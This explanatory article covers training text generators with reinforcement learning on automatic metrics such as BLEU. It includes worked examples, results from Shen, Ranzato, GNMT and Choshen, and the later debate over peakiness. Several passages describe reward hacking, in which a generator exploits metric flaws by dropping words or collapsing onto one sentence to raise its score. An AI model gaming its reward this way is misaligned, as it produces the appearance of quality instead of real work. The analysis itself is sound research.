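# How text generators degenerate when trained to maximise BLEU, style classifiers and other metrics

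## How text generators are trained on scores that have no gradient

A text generator is a program that writes text such as translations, photo captions, summaries and conversational replies. Modern ones are neural networks, which engineers usually train to assign high probability to text that people wrote. Since about 2015, many researchers have added a further stage that uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, to raise an automatic score of the finished text. Such a score is called a metric, and examples include BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. The score usually rises. Sometimes the text improves too, but sometimes it gets worse. Sentences break off, phrases repeat, content disappears, or the generator produces the same sentence for every input. Degeneration here means a loss of quality or variety while the reward rises or holds steady.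 Both the crude metrics and the arithmetic of the training method contribute to it.

### Likelihood training and the complaints against it

Nearly all of these generators are autoregressive. They build a text from left to right out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each new token depends on the input and on the tokens already produced. At every step the network puts out a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it and runs the network again, until the pick is a special end token. The probability of a complete text $y$ for an input $x$ is therefore a product of step probabilities,

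$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Likelihood training raises this product for human-written reference texts. In practice it minimises the loss $-\log p_\theta$, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Each term depends only on how much probability the network gave to the correct next token after the correct preceding ones. These terms change smoothly with the weights, so the loss has a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. In their survey *Neural Text Generation*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) judged that likelihood training converged faster and more robustly than the alternatives.

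Around 2015 two complaints against this way of training gained ground. One was that the network always continues a correct beginning during training, but in use it has to continue its own output, mistakes included. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) explained that an early error puts the network in a state that training never covered, so the next prediction is likely to be poor as well and errors accumulate. The paper proposed scheduled sampling, which randomly feeds the network either the true previous token or its own guess at each step of the sequence, and increases the share of guesses as training proceeds. On a standard set of captioned photographs, this raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the network only its own guesses from the start lowered BLEU to 11.2, because the early guesses are close to random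 and the network struggles to learn from them.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called the problem exposure bias, the name it still has. They also found a flaw in the coin-flip remedy. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far produced "I took a walk". The training target for the fifth position is still the fifth reference word, so the network learns to write "walk" again.

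The other complaint, which Ranzato and colleagues pressed just as hard, is that likelihood training scores one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished system on whole texts, using BLEU or a similar metric. Improving one measure does not necessarily improve the other. For example, Bengio and colleagues found that dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, improved the likelihood of their captions but lowered all three caption metrics they reported.

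Researchers still disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that nobody had separated it from an ordinary failure to generalise to new text, and that it should matter less in tasks like translation, where the source sentence keeps guiding the output. More recent measurements suggest that the mismatch is at least real in long outputs. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, trained a small language model on the written-out reasoning of a larger one, then compared its next-token predictions after its own text with its predictions after the larger model's text. The gap widened as the text grew longer. This doesn't fully answer Schmidt, because a gap between two sets of predictions isn't necessarily an error.

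Fixing exposure bias does not require training on a metric. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces on-policy distillation back to scheduled sampling and the work of Ranzato and colleagues. In on-policy distillation, a large model supplies token-by-token targets on text that a small model has produced, which exposes the small model to its own errors without using BLEU. The case for training on a metric therefore rests mainly on the mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation metric, and on the doubtful assumption that a metric good enough to rank systems is also good enough to train them.

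### BLEU, and why the gradient stops there

BLEU dates from 2002. It compares a machine translation with one or more human references by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. There is a cap: an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "the" ten times earns nothing extra. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty,

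$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right),$$

with $c$ the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a candidate could reach perfect precision with a handful of safe words. Scores run from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply them by 100.

Take the reference "the ferry leaves at nine tonight" and three candidates.

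| Candidate | Matches for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Brevity penalty | Smoothed BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ferry leaves at nine | 5/5, 4/4, 3/3, 2/2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B: the ferry departs at nine tonight | 5/6, 3/5, 1/4, 0/3 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| C: the ferry was late | 2/4, 1/3, 0/2, 0/1 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Candidate B means exactly what the reference means, but its plain BLEU is 0 because no run of four words matches, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, where counts are pooled over many sentences and zeros are rare. Training requires a score for each sentence, so researchers smooth BLEU. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), for instance, trained on a version called BLEU+1, which adds one to the matches and to the totals for the longer n-grams. The last column of the table shows BLEU+1 scores. Even with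 smoothing, candidate A, which omits the word "tonight", scores much higher than candidate B, the accurate paraphrase.

BLEU has no usable gradient with respect to the generator's weights because the generator has to choose discrete words before BLEU can score them. A small change to one weight almost always leaves the most probable token at each step unchanged, so the sentence and its BLEU score stay the same and the derivative is zero. A larger change eventually replaces a word, and the score jumps. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* also notes that one can evaluate a given sentence, but the evaluation doesn't show how to change the sentence smoothly to improve it. Replacing BLEU with a neural classifier doesn't solve the problem. Although the classifier itself is differentiable, its input is still the discrete words that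 the generator chose.

### The policy gradient

The way round is to give up on the score of one output and work with an average. If the generator draws its texts at random, its expected reward for an input is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward, the number that training tries to raise (here BLEU). The rewards are fixed numbers attached to texts, and the probabilities are smooth functions of the weights. So $J$ has a gradient even though $r$ has none. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

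$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over the generator's own samples, so a single sample gives an estimate of it. Each training step draws a text from the generator, scores it, computes the gradient of its log-probability exactly as likelihood training does for a reference text, multiplies that gradient by the reward, and uses the result to update the generator. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called this family of rules REINFORCE and proved that the estimate is correct on average. Such methods are called policy gradient methods because reinforcement learning researchers call whatever chooses actions a policy. Lu and colleagues observe that likelihood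 training is the special case in which the texts come from people and every text has a reward of 1.

Because BLEU is never negative, the raw rule pushes up the probability of every sampled text that scores above zero, including bad ones. Bad texts become less probable only as higher-scoring texts take probability from them over many samples. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the score and multiply by $r(y)-b$ instead, so that texts scoring above the baseline become more probable and texts below it less so. This changes the noise in the gradient but not its average, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log p]=b\,\nabla\sum_y p=0$, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled text. Williams's analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline over another, and later researchers have tried several. Ranzato and colleagues fitted a small linear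 predictor of the coming reward, while self-critical training uses the score of the generator's own most probable output.

We can work through an update by hand using the three ferry sentences. Suppose the generator can produce only these, with probabilities 0.30 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.10 for C. A softmax computes these probabilities from three adjustable numbers, called logits, by exponentiating and then normalising them. The expected reward is $0.30\times0.82+0.60\times0.49+0.10\times0.27=0.567$, which can serve as the baseline.

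Suppose the model draws A, whose reward exceeds the baseline by 0.253. For a softmax, the gradient of the drawn candidate's log-probability is $1-p$ for its own logit and $-p$ for each of the others, where $p$ is the probability of the candidate that the logit belongs to. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by $0.253\times0.70=0.177$, B's falls by $0.253\times0.60=0.152$ and C's falls by 0.025. The new probabilities are 0.37, 0.53 and 0.10, and the expected reward rises to 0.590.

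If the draw had been C, whose reward is 0.297 below the baseline, C's probability would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.07. Without a baseline, the same draw would have raised it to 0.14. Drawing B, the correct paraphrase, lowers B's probability from 0.60 to 0.59 because its reward of 0.49 is below the average. Averaged over draws according to their probability, the update changes A's logit by +0.076, B's by −0.046 and C's by −0.030, with or without the baseline. The algorithm is working as designed when it moves probability from an accurate sentence to one with a missing word, because the sentence with the missing word has the higher reward.

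When the model generates a whole sentence, the reward arrives once, at the end, and applies equally to every token. Ranzato and colleagues show that the update at each position has the same form as in likelihood training, except that the sampled word replaces the reference word and the factor $r-b$ scales the update. A wrong word in an otherwise good sentence therefore gains probability along with the words around it, and it takes many samples to distinguish its effect on the reward from theirs.

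### Minimum risk training

One answer to the noise is to score many candidates for each input. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, took over a method from older, non-neural translation systems. Risk is expected loss, and with negative sentence-level BLEU as the loss, minimising risk is the same as maximising expected BLEU. For each source sentence their procedure samples up to 100 translations, discards duplicates, adds the human reference, and gives each member of the resulting set $S$ a weight

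$$Q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

Training then lowers the average loss under $Q$. Shen and colleagues chose 0.005 for the exponent $\alpha$, which flattens the weights until improbable candidates count almost as much as probable ones. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the BLEU score fell dramatically.

Within the set, one candidate can gain weight only if others lose it. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) notes that this has an effect similar to a baseline. However, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the sampled and renormalised version does not optimise expected reward, and can settle on parameters that are not even a local maximum of it. Including the reference in the set also departs from REINFORCE,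 and probably helps, because every update then involves a human-written text with a top score.

Minimum-risk training raised the BLEU of Shen and colleagues' likelihood-trained Chinese–English system from 30.70 to 37.34 on the validation set and by up to 7.2 points on the test sets. English–French and English–German gained only about 1.5 points each. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because the European data had one reference per sentence, while the Chinese data had four. They also asked two people to compare 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. Both preferred the minimum-risk version in a little over half the cases and the likelihood version in just under a quarter. The study was small, but it is direct evidence that training on BLEU can improve text as readers see it.

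The same experiments showed that training on one metric can worsen scores on others. When Shen and colleagues trained on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, TER improved from 60.85 to 53.83 (lower is better). But BLEU fell slightly, from 30.48 to 30.14, and NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams, fell from 8.26 to 6.02. Surprisingly, training on BLEU produced a slightly better TER than training on TER did. Shen and colleagues suspect this is because scoring sentences one by one differs from scoring a whole test set.

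### MIXER and the gradual handover

Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE with a single sample per input, and their main difficulty was getting training started. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, the number of possible texts is enormous. An untrained generator produces random strings of words, nearly all of which score zero, and a policy gradient can learn only from differences in reward. The generator is therefore first trained on likelihood, which concentrates probability on plausible words. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely words at each step. On their data, it was close to 10,000 for a random network and about 50 for a trained one. Reward training then starts from this likelihood-trained generator, called the starting model, and almost every later system has one.

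The MIXER algorithm (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) starts with some epochs of pure likelihood training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps the likelihood loss for the rest. The part trained with REINFORCE gradually extends towards the front. In a 15-word sentence with steps of three, the reward first applies to words 13 to 15, then 10 to 15, then 7 to 15, until it covers the whole sentence. Because the 

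change is gradual, the generator explores from a sensible beginning at every stage. MIXER is an early example of training with a mixed objective, a loss that adds a likelihood term to the reward term.

Both ingredients were necessary. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, and the mixed loss also failed to train without the gradual schedule. The full method scored higher than likelihood training on all three of their tasks. It raised ROUGE-2 (a measure of shared word pairs) from 13.01 to 16.22 on headline writing, and BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captioning.

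These gains depended partly on which metric was used. On headlines, MIXER trained on BLEU reached a BLEU of 9.32, against 8.16 for likelihood training. MIXER trained on ROUGE had the best ROUGE score but a BLEU of only 5.80, worse than with no reward training at all. Ranzato and colleagues read this as showing how important it is to optimise the metric used at test time. The result equally supports the conclusion that at least one of the two metrics is a poor measure of headline quality, since they disagree about whether training on ROUGE helped.

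### The best-scoring distribution is a single text

Expected reward $J$ is an average of fixed rewards, weighted by the output probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from candidate B to candidate A raises $J$ by $0.01\times(0.82-0.49)=0.0033$, whether A currently has a probability of 0.30 or 0.95. Because this gain never shrinks, $J$ reaches its maximum, leaving aside sampling and training schedules, only when all the probability is on the text with the highest reward. If A, B and C are the only possible texts, a generator at that maximum would write A every time.

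Shen and colleagues illustrate minimum risk training with a table of three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. As the probability of the best candidate rises from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the risk falls from −0.50 to −0.61, −0.71 and −0.83. The table stops there, but minimising the risk fully would raise that probability to 1 and lower the risk to −1.0.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the general result that the generator that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or shares it among several if they tie. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In a footnote, they acknowledge that one good output per input may be enough for translation or summarisation. They answer that the full distribution is still useful, for example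 for measuring the generator's uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

The reply has some merit, but how much depends on the reward. With BLEU and one reference, the top-scoring text for a training input is the reference itself, which is harmless. (The ferry example excluded the reference from the candidates.) But a generator must also handle new inputs without their references, so it learns habits that score well on average, and dropping a risky last word may be one of them. A reward that ignores the input is more dangerous. If a classifier scores only how positive a sentence sounds, the same sentence scores highest for every input, and that sentence may be very strange if the classifier wrongly gives strange text a high score.

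Real training runs stop well short of this maximum because of limits that are not part of the score itself. Training can only reinforce texts that the generator samples, and as Choshen and colleagues point out, those are mostly texts that already had a high probability under the starting model. Researchers also stop training early, keep a likelihood term in the loss, or subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the generator moves away from the starting model.

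### Three outcomes to keep apart

Researchers who report that training on a metric went wrong may mean different kinds of failure, which require different evidence. In the mildest case, the score rises but the quality of the text does not. The outputs look normal, so only human readers or a second metric with different weaknesses can detect the problem.

Sometimes the text is visibly corrupt: sentences stop in the middle, phrases repeat, or words are strung together without grammar. The usual explanation is reward gaming, in which the generator earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the metric instead of producing good text. Many papers call this reward hacking, and Candidate A is a mild example of it.

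Collapse onto a few sentences is harder to notice, because each sentence may be good on its own. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no metric applied to outputs one at a time can detect it, since the collapsed outputs do score well. Detecting it requires measuring variety across many outputs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found in a theoretical analysis that without a KL penalty, output variety keeps declining during policy-gradient training, which fits the linearity argument. Collapse and corruption can also occur together, when the sentence that scores highest for every input is itself broken. Korbak and colleagues count both lost fluency and lost diversity as symptoms of degeneration, and list reports of it in translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code.

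"Degeneration" also refers to the repetitive loops ("I don't know. I don't know.") that can appear in text decoded from a generator trained only to maximise likelihood. This is a different problem, because that generator isn't trained on a reward.

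## From 2016: translation tuned to BLEU, and the dispute over what the reward teaches

In 2016 Google tried reward training on GNMT, a neural translation system meant for everyday use. Google developed it to succeed its phrase-based translator, which assembled sentences from stored fragments. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained GNMT on likelihood and then used a policy gradient to raise its BLEU score. BLEU rose on one of two language pairs, but people who rated the translations saw no improvement. Three years later Choshen and colleagues asked whether BLEU gains like this came from the reward at all.

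### GLEU and the GNMT objective

Wu, Schuster and colleagues did not use BLEU itself as the reward, because it behaves badly on single sentences. They replaced it with a score they called GLEU. It counts all runs of one to four tokens in the output and in the reference, finds the number $m$ that match, and takes the lower of precision and recall:

$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{m}{n_{\text{output}}},\;\frac{m}{n_{\text{reference}}}\right),$$

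where the denominators are the total numbers of such runs in each text. GLEU pools the counts for all four lengths before dividing, so a sentence without a four-word match no longer scores zero. It needs no brevity penalty either, since an output that leaves words out loses recall. Wu, Schuster and colleagues found that it tracked BLEU well over whole test sets.

On the ferry sentences, GLEU gives 0.78 to candidate A, which omits "tonight", 0.50 to the accurate paraphrase B, and 0.17 to C. GLEU avoids the smoothing problem but ranks the candidates in the same order as BLEU.

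For each source sentence the system drew 15 translations and subtracted their average score from the reward. The full objective was

$$0.017\,\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)+\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big],$$

with $y^*$ the reference and $r$ the GLEU score. The weight of 0.017 on the likelihood term looks negligible, but the reward term can be small too once the average has been subtracted. In effect the reference gets the same push as a sampled translation that beats the average by 0.017.

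Reward training began only after likelihood training had converged, and it stopped when BLEU no longer improved on a development set (held-out data used for tuning). For English–French, with 36 million sentence pairs, likelihood training took about six days on 96 graphics processors, and reward training took about three more.

### Higher BLEU, the same ratings

For English–French, average BLEU over eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set.

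Part of the French gain could also be achieved with a fix that takes much less computation. GNMT chooses its output by beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and picks the most probable complete one. Each extra word multiplies the translation's probability by a number below 1, so the search favours short outputs. Wu, Schuster and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting scores for length and penalising translations that neglected part of the source. On the French development set, the two corrections raised the likelihood-trained model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU, but the reward-trained model only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reward training therefore added 1.7 points with the plain search and 0.8 with the corrected one. The paper's explanation is that the reward had already taught the model to cover the whole source sentence.

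The human test used ensembles, each combining the predictions of eight models. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 English sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English–French system | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| GNMT, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| GNMT, with reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

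Wu, Schuster and colleagues offered three possible explanations: the sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. Their results allow a rough check of the second. GNMT scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system, and its average rating was 0.59 points higher. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. The rate may not apply to a model before and after reward training, because GNMT and the phrase-based system work on different principles and may differ in other ways, but the comparison still makes the third explanation harder to dismiss.

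The result cast doubt on whether reward training improved translations or only their BLEU scores, so Google's team left this training out of its experiments on the company's production data, which were hundreds of times larger than the public datasets.

This result is compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding that readers preferred the reward-trained translations. Their Chinese–English system had started out weaker and gained about seven points of BLEU. Readers noticed that improvement but not Google's, which was less than one point.

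Later systems mostly produced small gains. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) used a BLEU reward to train Transformers, the network design that had by then replaced GNMT's. The reward alone added 0.20 BLEU for English–German, 0.34 for English–Chinese and 0.41 for Chinese–English. Adding a likelihood term with a weight of 0.3, which in other tasks also keeps the text readable, raised the gains to 0.46, 0.51 and 0.75. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) judged it difficult to improve strong modern systems by reinforcement learning once they also trained on back-translated text, which is target-language text machine-translated into the source language. That is slightly too pessimistic, since Wu, Tian and colleagues still gained 0.6 BLEU on a Chinese–English system that used such data. However, they ran no human evaluation,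 so we don't know whether readers would have noticed the improvement.

One of their side results may help explain why the gains were so small. Subtracting a learned baseline made no difference, which they attributed to the model concentrating its probability so heavily that its sampled translations were all similar. If the samples are nearly alike, their rewards differ little, and training has little basis for favouring one over another.

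### A proof about minimum risk training

The proof by Choshen and colleagues that minimum risk training does not maximise expected reward is a small counterexample. A generator has three possible outputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. A single parameter $\theta$ sets their probabilities to $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$. The expected reward is then

$$R(\theta)=\theta+0.5\,(1-\theta-2\theta^2)=0.5+0.5\,\theta-\theta^2,$$

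which is highest at $\theta=0.25$. Minimum risk training with two samples per step settles near 0.295 instead. It adjusts the weights inside each sample but ignores how a change in $\theta$ alters which samples come up. If both draws are $a$, for instance, the weight on $a$ is 1 whatever $\theta$ is, and the step teaches nothing.

In this example the mistake lowers expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 at the right value to 0.5605 at the wrong one. Choshen and colleagues point out that the two solutions can be arbitrarily far apart if the generator is parametrised differently. The proof removes the theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't explain the practical results, which were often better than those of plain REINFORCE.

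### Why an unlikely word stays unlikely

The more damaging criticism concerns speed. For a single choice among words, the expected change in a word's logit from one REINFORCE step is proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is the word's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. This is the quantity that moved candidate A by +0.076 in the ferry example. The factor $p_i$ appears because a generator can learn about a word only by producing it. Suppose the correct word has a probability of 0.001 and beats the average reward by 1. Its expected push is 0.001. A mediocre word with a probability of 0.4 that beats the average by only 0.1 gets a push of 0.04, which is forty times as strong.

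Choshen and colleagues measured how long the correct word takes to catch up with likelier ones. They applied REINFORCE directly to probability distributions over 30,715 words, taken from a trained translation Transformer. The reward was 2 for the correct word, 1 for each of the ten initially likeliest words, and 0 for all others. This is easier than real training because the reward is free of noise and is given for individual words. They also used a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual one, because smaller rates produced no improvement.

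Even so, the correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. Words that started below fourth place hardly gained after a million steps, roughly the amount of training a real system receives. When a real German–English system did not already rank the reference word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time. Reward training could therefore fix near misses but little else. Choshen and colleagues remark that re-ranking the model's own candidates could fix those more easily.

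### Peakiness and the constant reward

If the correct words do not become more probable, the better BLEU scores need another explanation. Choshen and colleagues proposed peakiness, the tendency of already probable words to become more probable. They measured it by the probability of the top word, the total probability of the top ten words, and entropy, which is low when probability is concentrated on a few words.

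The effect occurs even when the reward is uninformative. If every output gets a reward of 1 and no baseline is subtracted, every $r_i$ equals $\bar r$ and the expected change is zero, but individual steps still move the probabilities. For example, suppose two words have probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.1. Four times out of five, the model draws the more likely word, whose probability rises to about 0.806. Otherwise it draws the other word, and the more likely word's probability drops to about 0.773. The average change is close to zero, but a typical step favours the word that was already more likely. In the simulations, a single step with a constant reward lowered average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. With the informative reward, 100,000 steps lowered it from 3 to about 0.001, so the model produced the same output almost every time.

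Work on reinforcement learning outside language found related behaviour. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports that with lower baselines, entropy tends to fall faster and the learner more often gets stuck on an inferior choice. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses a "committal rate" to measure how aggressively an algorithm commits to an action it keeps sampling, and argues that a baseline helps by restraining this commitment. Training on a BLEU reward without a baseline lacks that restraint.

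Choshen and colleagues then repeated the test on the real German–English system. Training on expected BLEU raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73 and reduced average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. Training with a constant reward of 1, which contains no information about translation, raised BLEU to 30.72.

They also found that the system stopped learning when they subtracted a constant from the reward to bring its expected value to zero. In theory the subtraction should have helped, as it did in their simulations. They took this as a further sign that the gains came from raising the probability of whatever the model sampled.

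The gains under constant reward were only 0.4 BLEU, and they are hard to explain, because updates that average zero should not reliably improve a model. Early stopping may have contributed. If training changes the model at random and researchers keep the version with the best development score, that version will tend to look slightly better than the starting model. However, Choshen and colleagues report that the improvement was stable across repeated runs and starting models.

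### How sharpening alone can raise BLEU

Raising every probability to a power above 1 and renormalising makes a distribution sharper without changing how the words rank by probability. Lowering the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits, has the same effect. Whether this improves the text depends on how the program picks its words.

Sharpening helps if the model draws its words at random. Suppose each draw has a 5% chance of producing a bad word. A 20-word sentence then has a 36% chance of containing no bad words. If sharpening cuts the risk to 2% per word, that chance rises to 67%, even though the model has learned nothing about translation.

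If the program always takes the single most probable next word, uniform sharpening changes nothing, because the most probable word stays the same.

Beam search compares the probabilities of whole sentences. Suppose the model has written "the ferry leaves at nine" and assigns a probability of 0.45 to ending there and 0.55 to adding "tonight". After "tonight", it ends with a probability of 0.80. Given the first five words, the short sentence therefore has a probability of 0.45 and the full one $0.55\times0.80=0.44$. Beam search returns the short one, whose smoothed BLEU is 0.82.

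Squaring all the probabilities and renormalising lowers the probability of ending after "nine" to 0.40 and raises that of adding "tonight" to 0.60. The probability of ending after "tonight" rises to 0.94. The full sentence, which has a perfect BLEU score, now has a probability of 0.56 and is the most probable output. Sharpening has recovered the missing word just by reducing how much each additional word lowers the sentence's probability. It helps only where the model's most probable choices are already mostly right. If ending after "nine" had started out more likely, by 0.55 to 0.45, the same operation would have strengthened the error.

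This account would fit the GNMT finding that length corrections mattered less after reward training, but a reward that taught the model to produce complete translations would produce the same pattern.

The experimental support that Choshen and colleagues cite comes from generators that, unlike translation systems, write news-like sentences without any input. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared likelihood training of these generators with adversarial training, in which a second network rewards text that it wrongly classifies as human writing. On a synthetic test of quality, where lower is better, the likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at normal temperature and 4.58 near zero, while the best adversarial system scored 6.91. Lowering the temperature was therefore enough to beat the adversarial systems, but it reduced variety. At a temperature of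 zero, the model produced the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

Those were random samples scored for quality alone. A translation program's output is constrained by a source sentence and usually chosen by beam search, so the effect may be much larger or smaller there. The constant-reward experiment is the direct evidence for translation, and other researchers could try to repeat it.

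### A second test, with a change of domain

Samuel Kiegeland and Julia Kreutzer did so in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They suspected that Choshen and colleagues' system had too little left to learn from the reward, because it had already trained on the same data. So they ran two German–English experiments. In the in-domain one, both the initial training and the reward training used about 160,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT14, a collection of transcribed talks. In the cross-domain one, the starting model was trained on 3.9 million pairs of WMT15 data, and reward training then used the talks. During that second stage, the model received only the BLEU scores of its own translations, never the reference translations of the talks.

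They tried several rewards, including BLEU rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and BLEU minus a running average, both of which can be negative. They also varied exploration by sampling at temperatures above or below 1. The table gives BLEU with a beam size of five and, for the cross-domain runs, the average change in the probability of the model's top word and of the reference word.

| Training | In-domain BLEU | Cross-domain BLEU | Top word | Reference word |
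|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | – | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | +0.521 | −0.123 |
| BLEU, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 | +0.357 | +0.082 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 | +0.400 | +0.095 |
| BLEU, rescaled | 34.30 | 23.50 | +0.397 | +0.098 |
| BLEU, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 | +0.430 | +0.102 |
| BLEU minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | +0.428 | +0.103 |
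| Minimum risk, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | +0.482 | +0.126 |

In-domain, all the results fall within about half a point of each other, so a constant reward can't score much worse than an informative one. Across domains, the informative rewards gained between 1.2 and 6.7 points. With a constant reward, the model became much peakier and its scores deteriorated during training. The unchanged 20.35 in the table is apparently the starting model's score. A tenfold lower learning rate prevented the damage but raised BLEU by only 0.09. Self-training, in which the model learns from its own translations as though they were references, also increased peakiness without improving BLEU.

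Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that peakiness alone cannot explain improvements in BLEU. The constant-reward and self-training runs support this conclusion well. The other runs support it less clearly than the paper suggests, because among the models trained with informative rewards, the peakier ones mostly scored higher. The probability of the reference word, shown in the last column, separates the runs better than peakiness does. The runs that made the reference word more probable raised BLEU, and larger increases in probability went with larger gains in BLEU, while the constant reward made the reference word less probable.

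The effects of sampling temperature were also mixed. In-domain, a higher temperature of 1.2 moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, which shows that low-ranked words can rise. Across domains, however, higher temperatures reduced BLEU and lower ones increased it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to the model's unfamiliarity with the new text, which means that most of the translations it samples when exploring are bad.

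They did not explain why a constant reward raised BLEU by 0.41 for Choshen and colleagues but by only 0.01 in their own in-domain test. The two groups used different data, learning rates and ways of assigning the reward to words, and any of these could be the cause.

### What survives on each side

Looking closely at the training rules resolves some of the disagreement. A constant reward can sharpen a generator only if there is no baseline. GNMT subtracts the average reward of 15 samples from each sample's reward, so a constant reward would become zero. In minimum risk training the weights sum to 1, so a constant reward makes the loss constant and its gradient zero. The gains in Google's French system, Shen and colleagues' work, and the last row of the table must therefore depend on differences in reward between candidates. These differences may still act partly by sharpening the generator,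 because probable words also tend to be better ones, but the effect seen with a constant reward cannot account for the gains.

The criticism about speed has held up better, and Choshen's group later proposed a remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) attributed the slowness to the size of the vocabulary, because a generator must sample each word to evaluate it. They trained systems from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English with either a normal vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens or one of 1,000. Reward training added 0.17 to 0.6 BLEU with the normal vocabularies and 0.83 to 1.59 with the small one. The small-vocabulary systems were still worse overall because they started from lower scores.

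Their other approach kept the vocabulary but replaced the network's final layer with frozen word representations from BERT, a language model trained on far more text. Similar words have similar representations, so what the generator learns about one word carries over to others like it. These systems beat ordinary reward training by 1.5 BLEU on average, and two professional translators rated them higher in all four languages. More than half of the BLEU advantage was present before reward training began. Reward training then added about 0.65 BLEU, compared with 0.22 in the ordinary systems. The human ratings therefore support the approach as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the reward.

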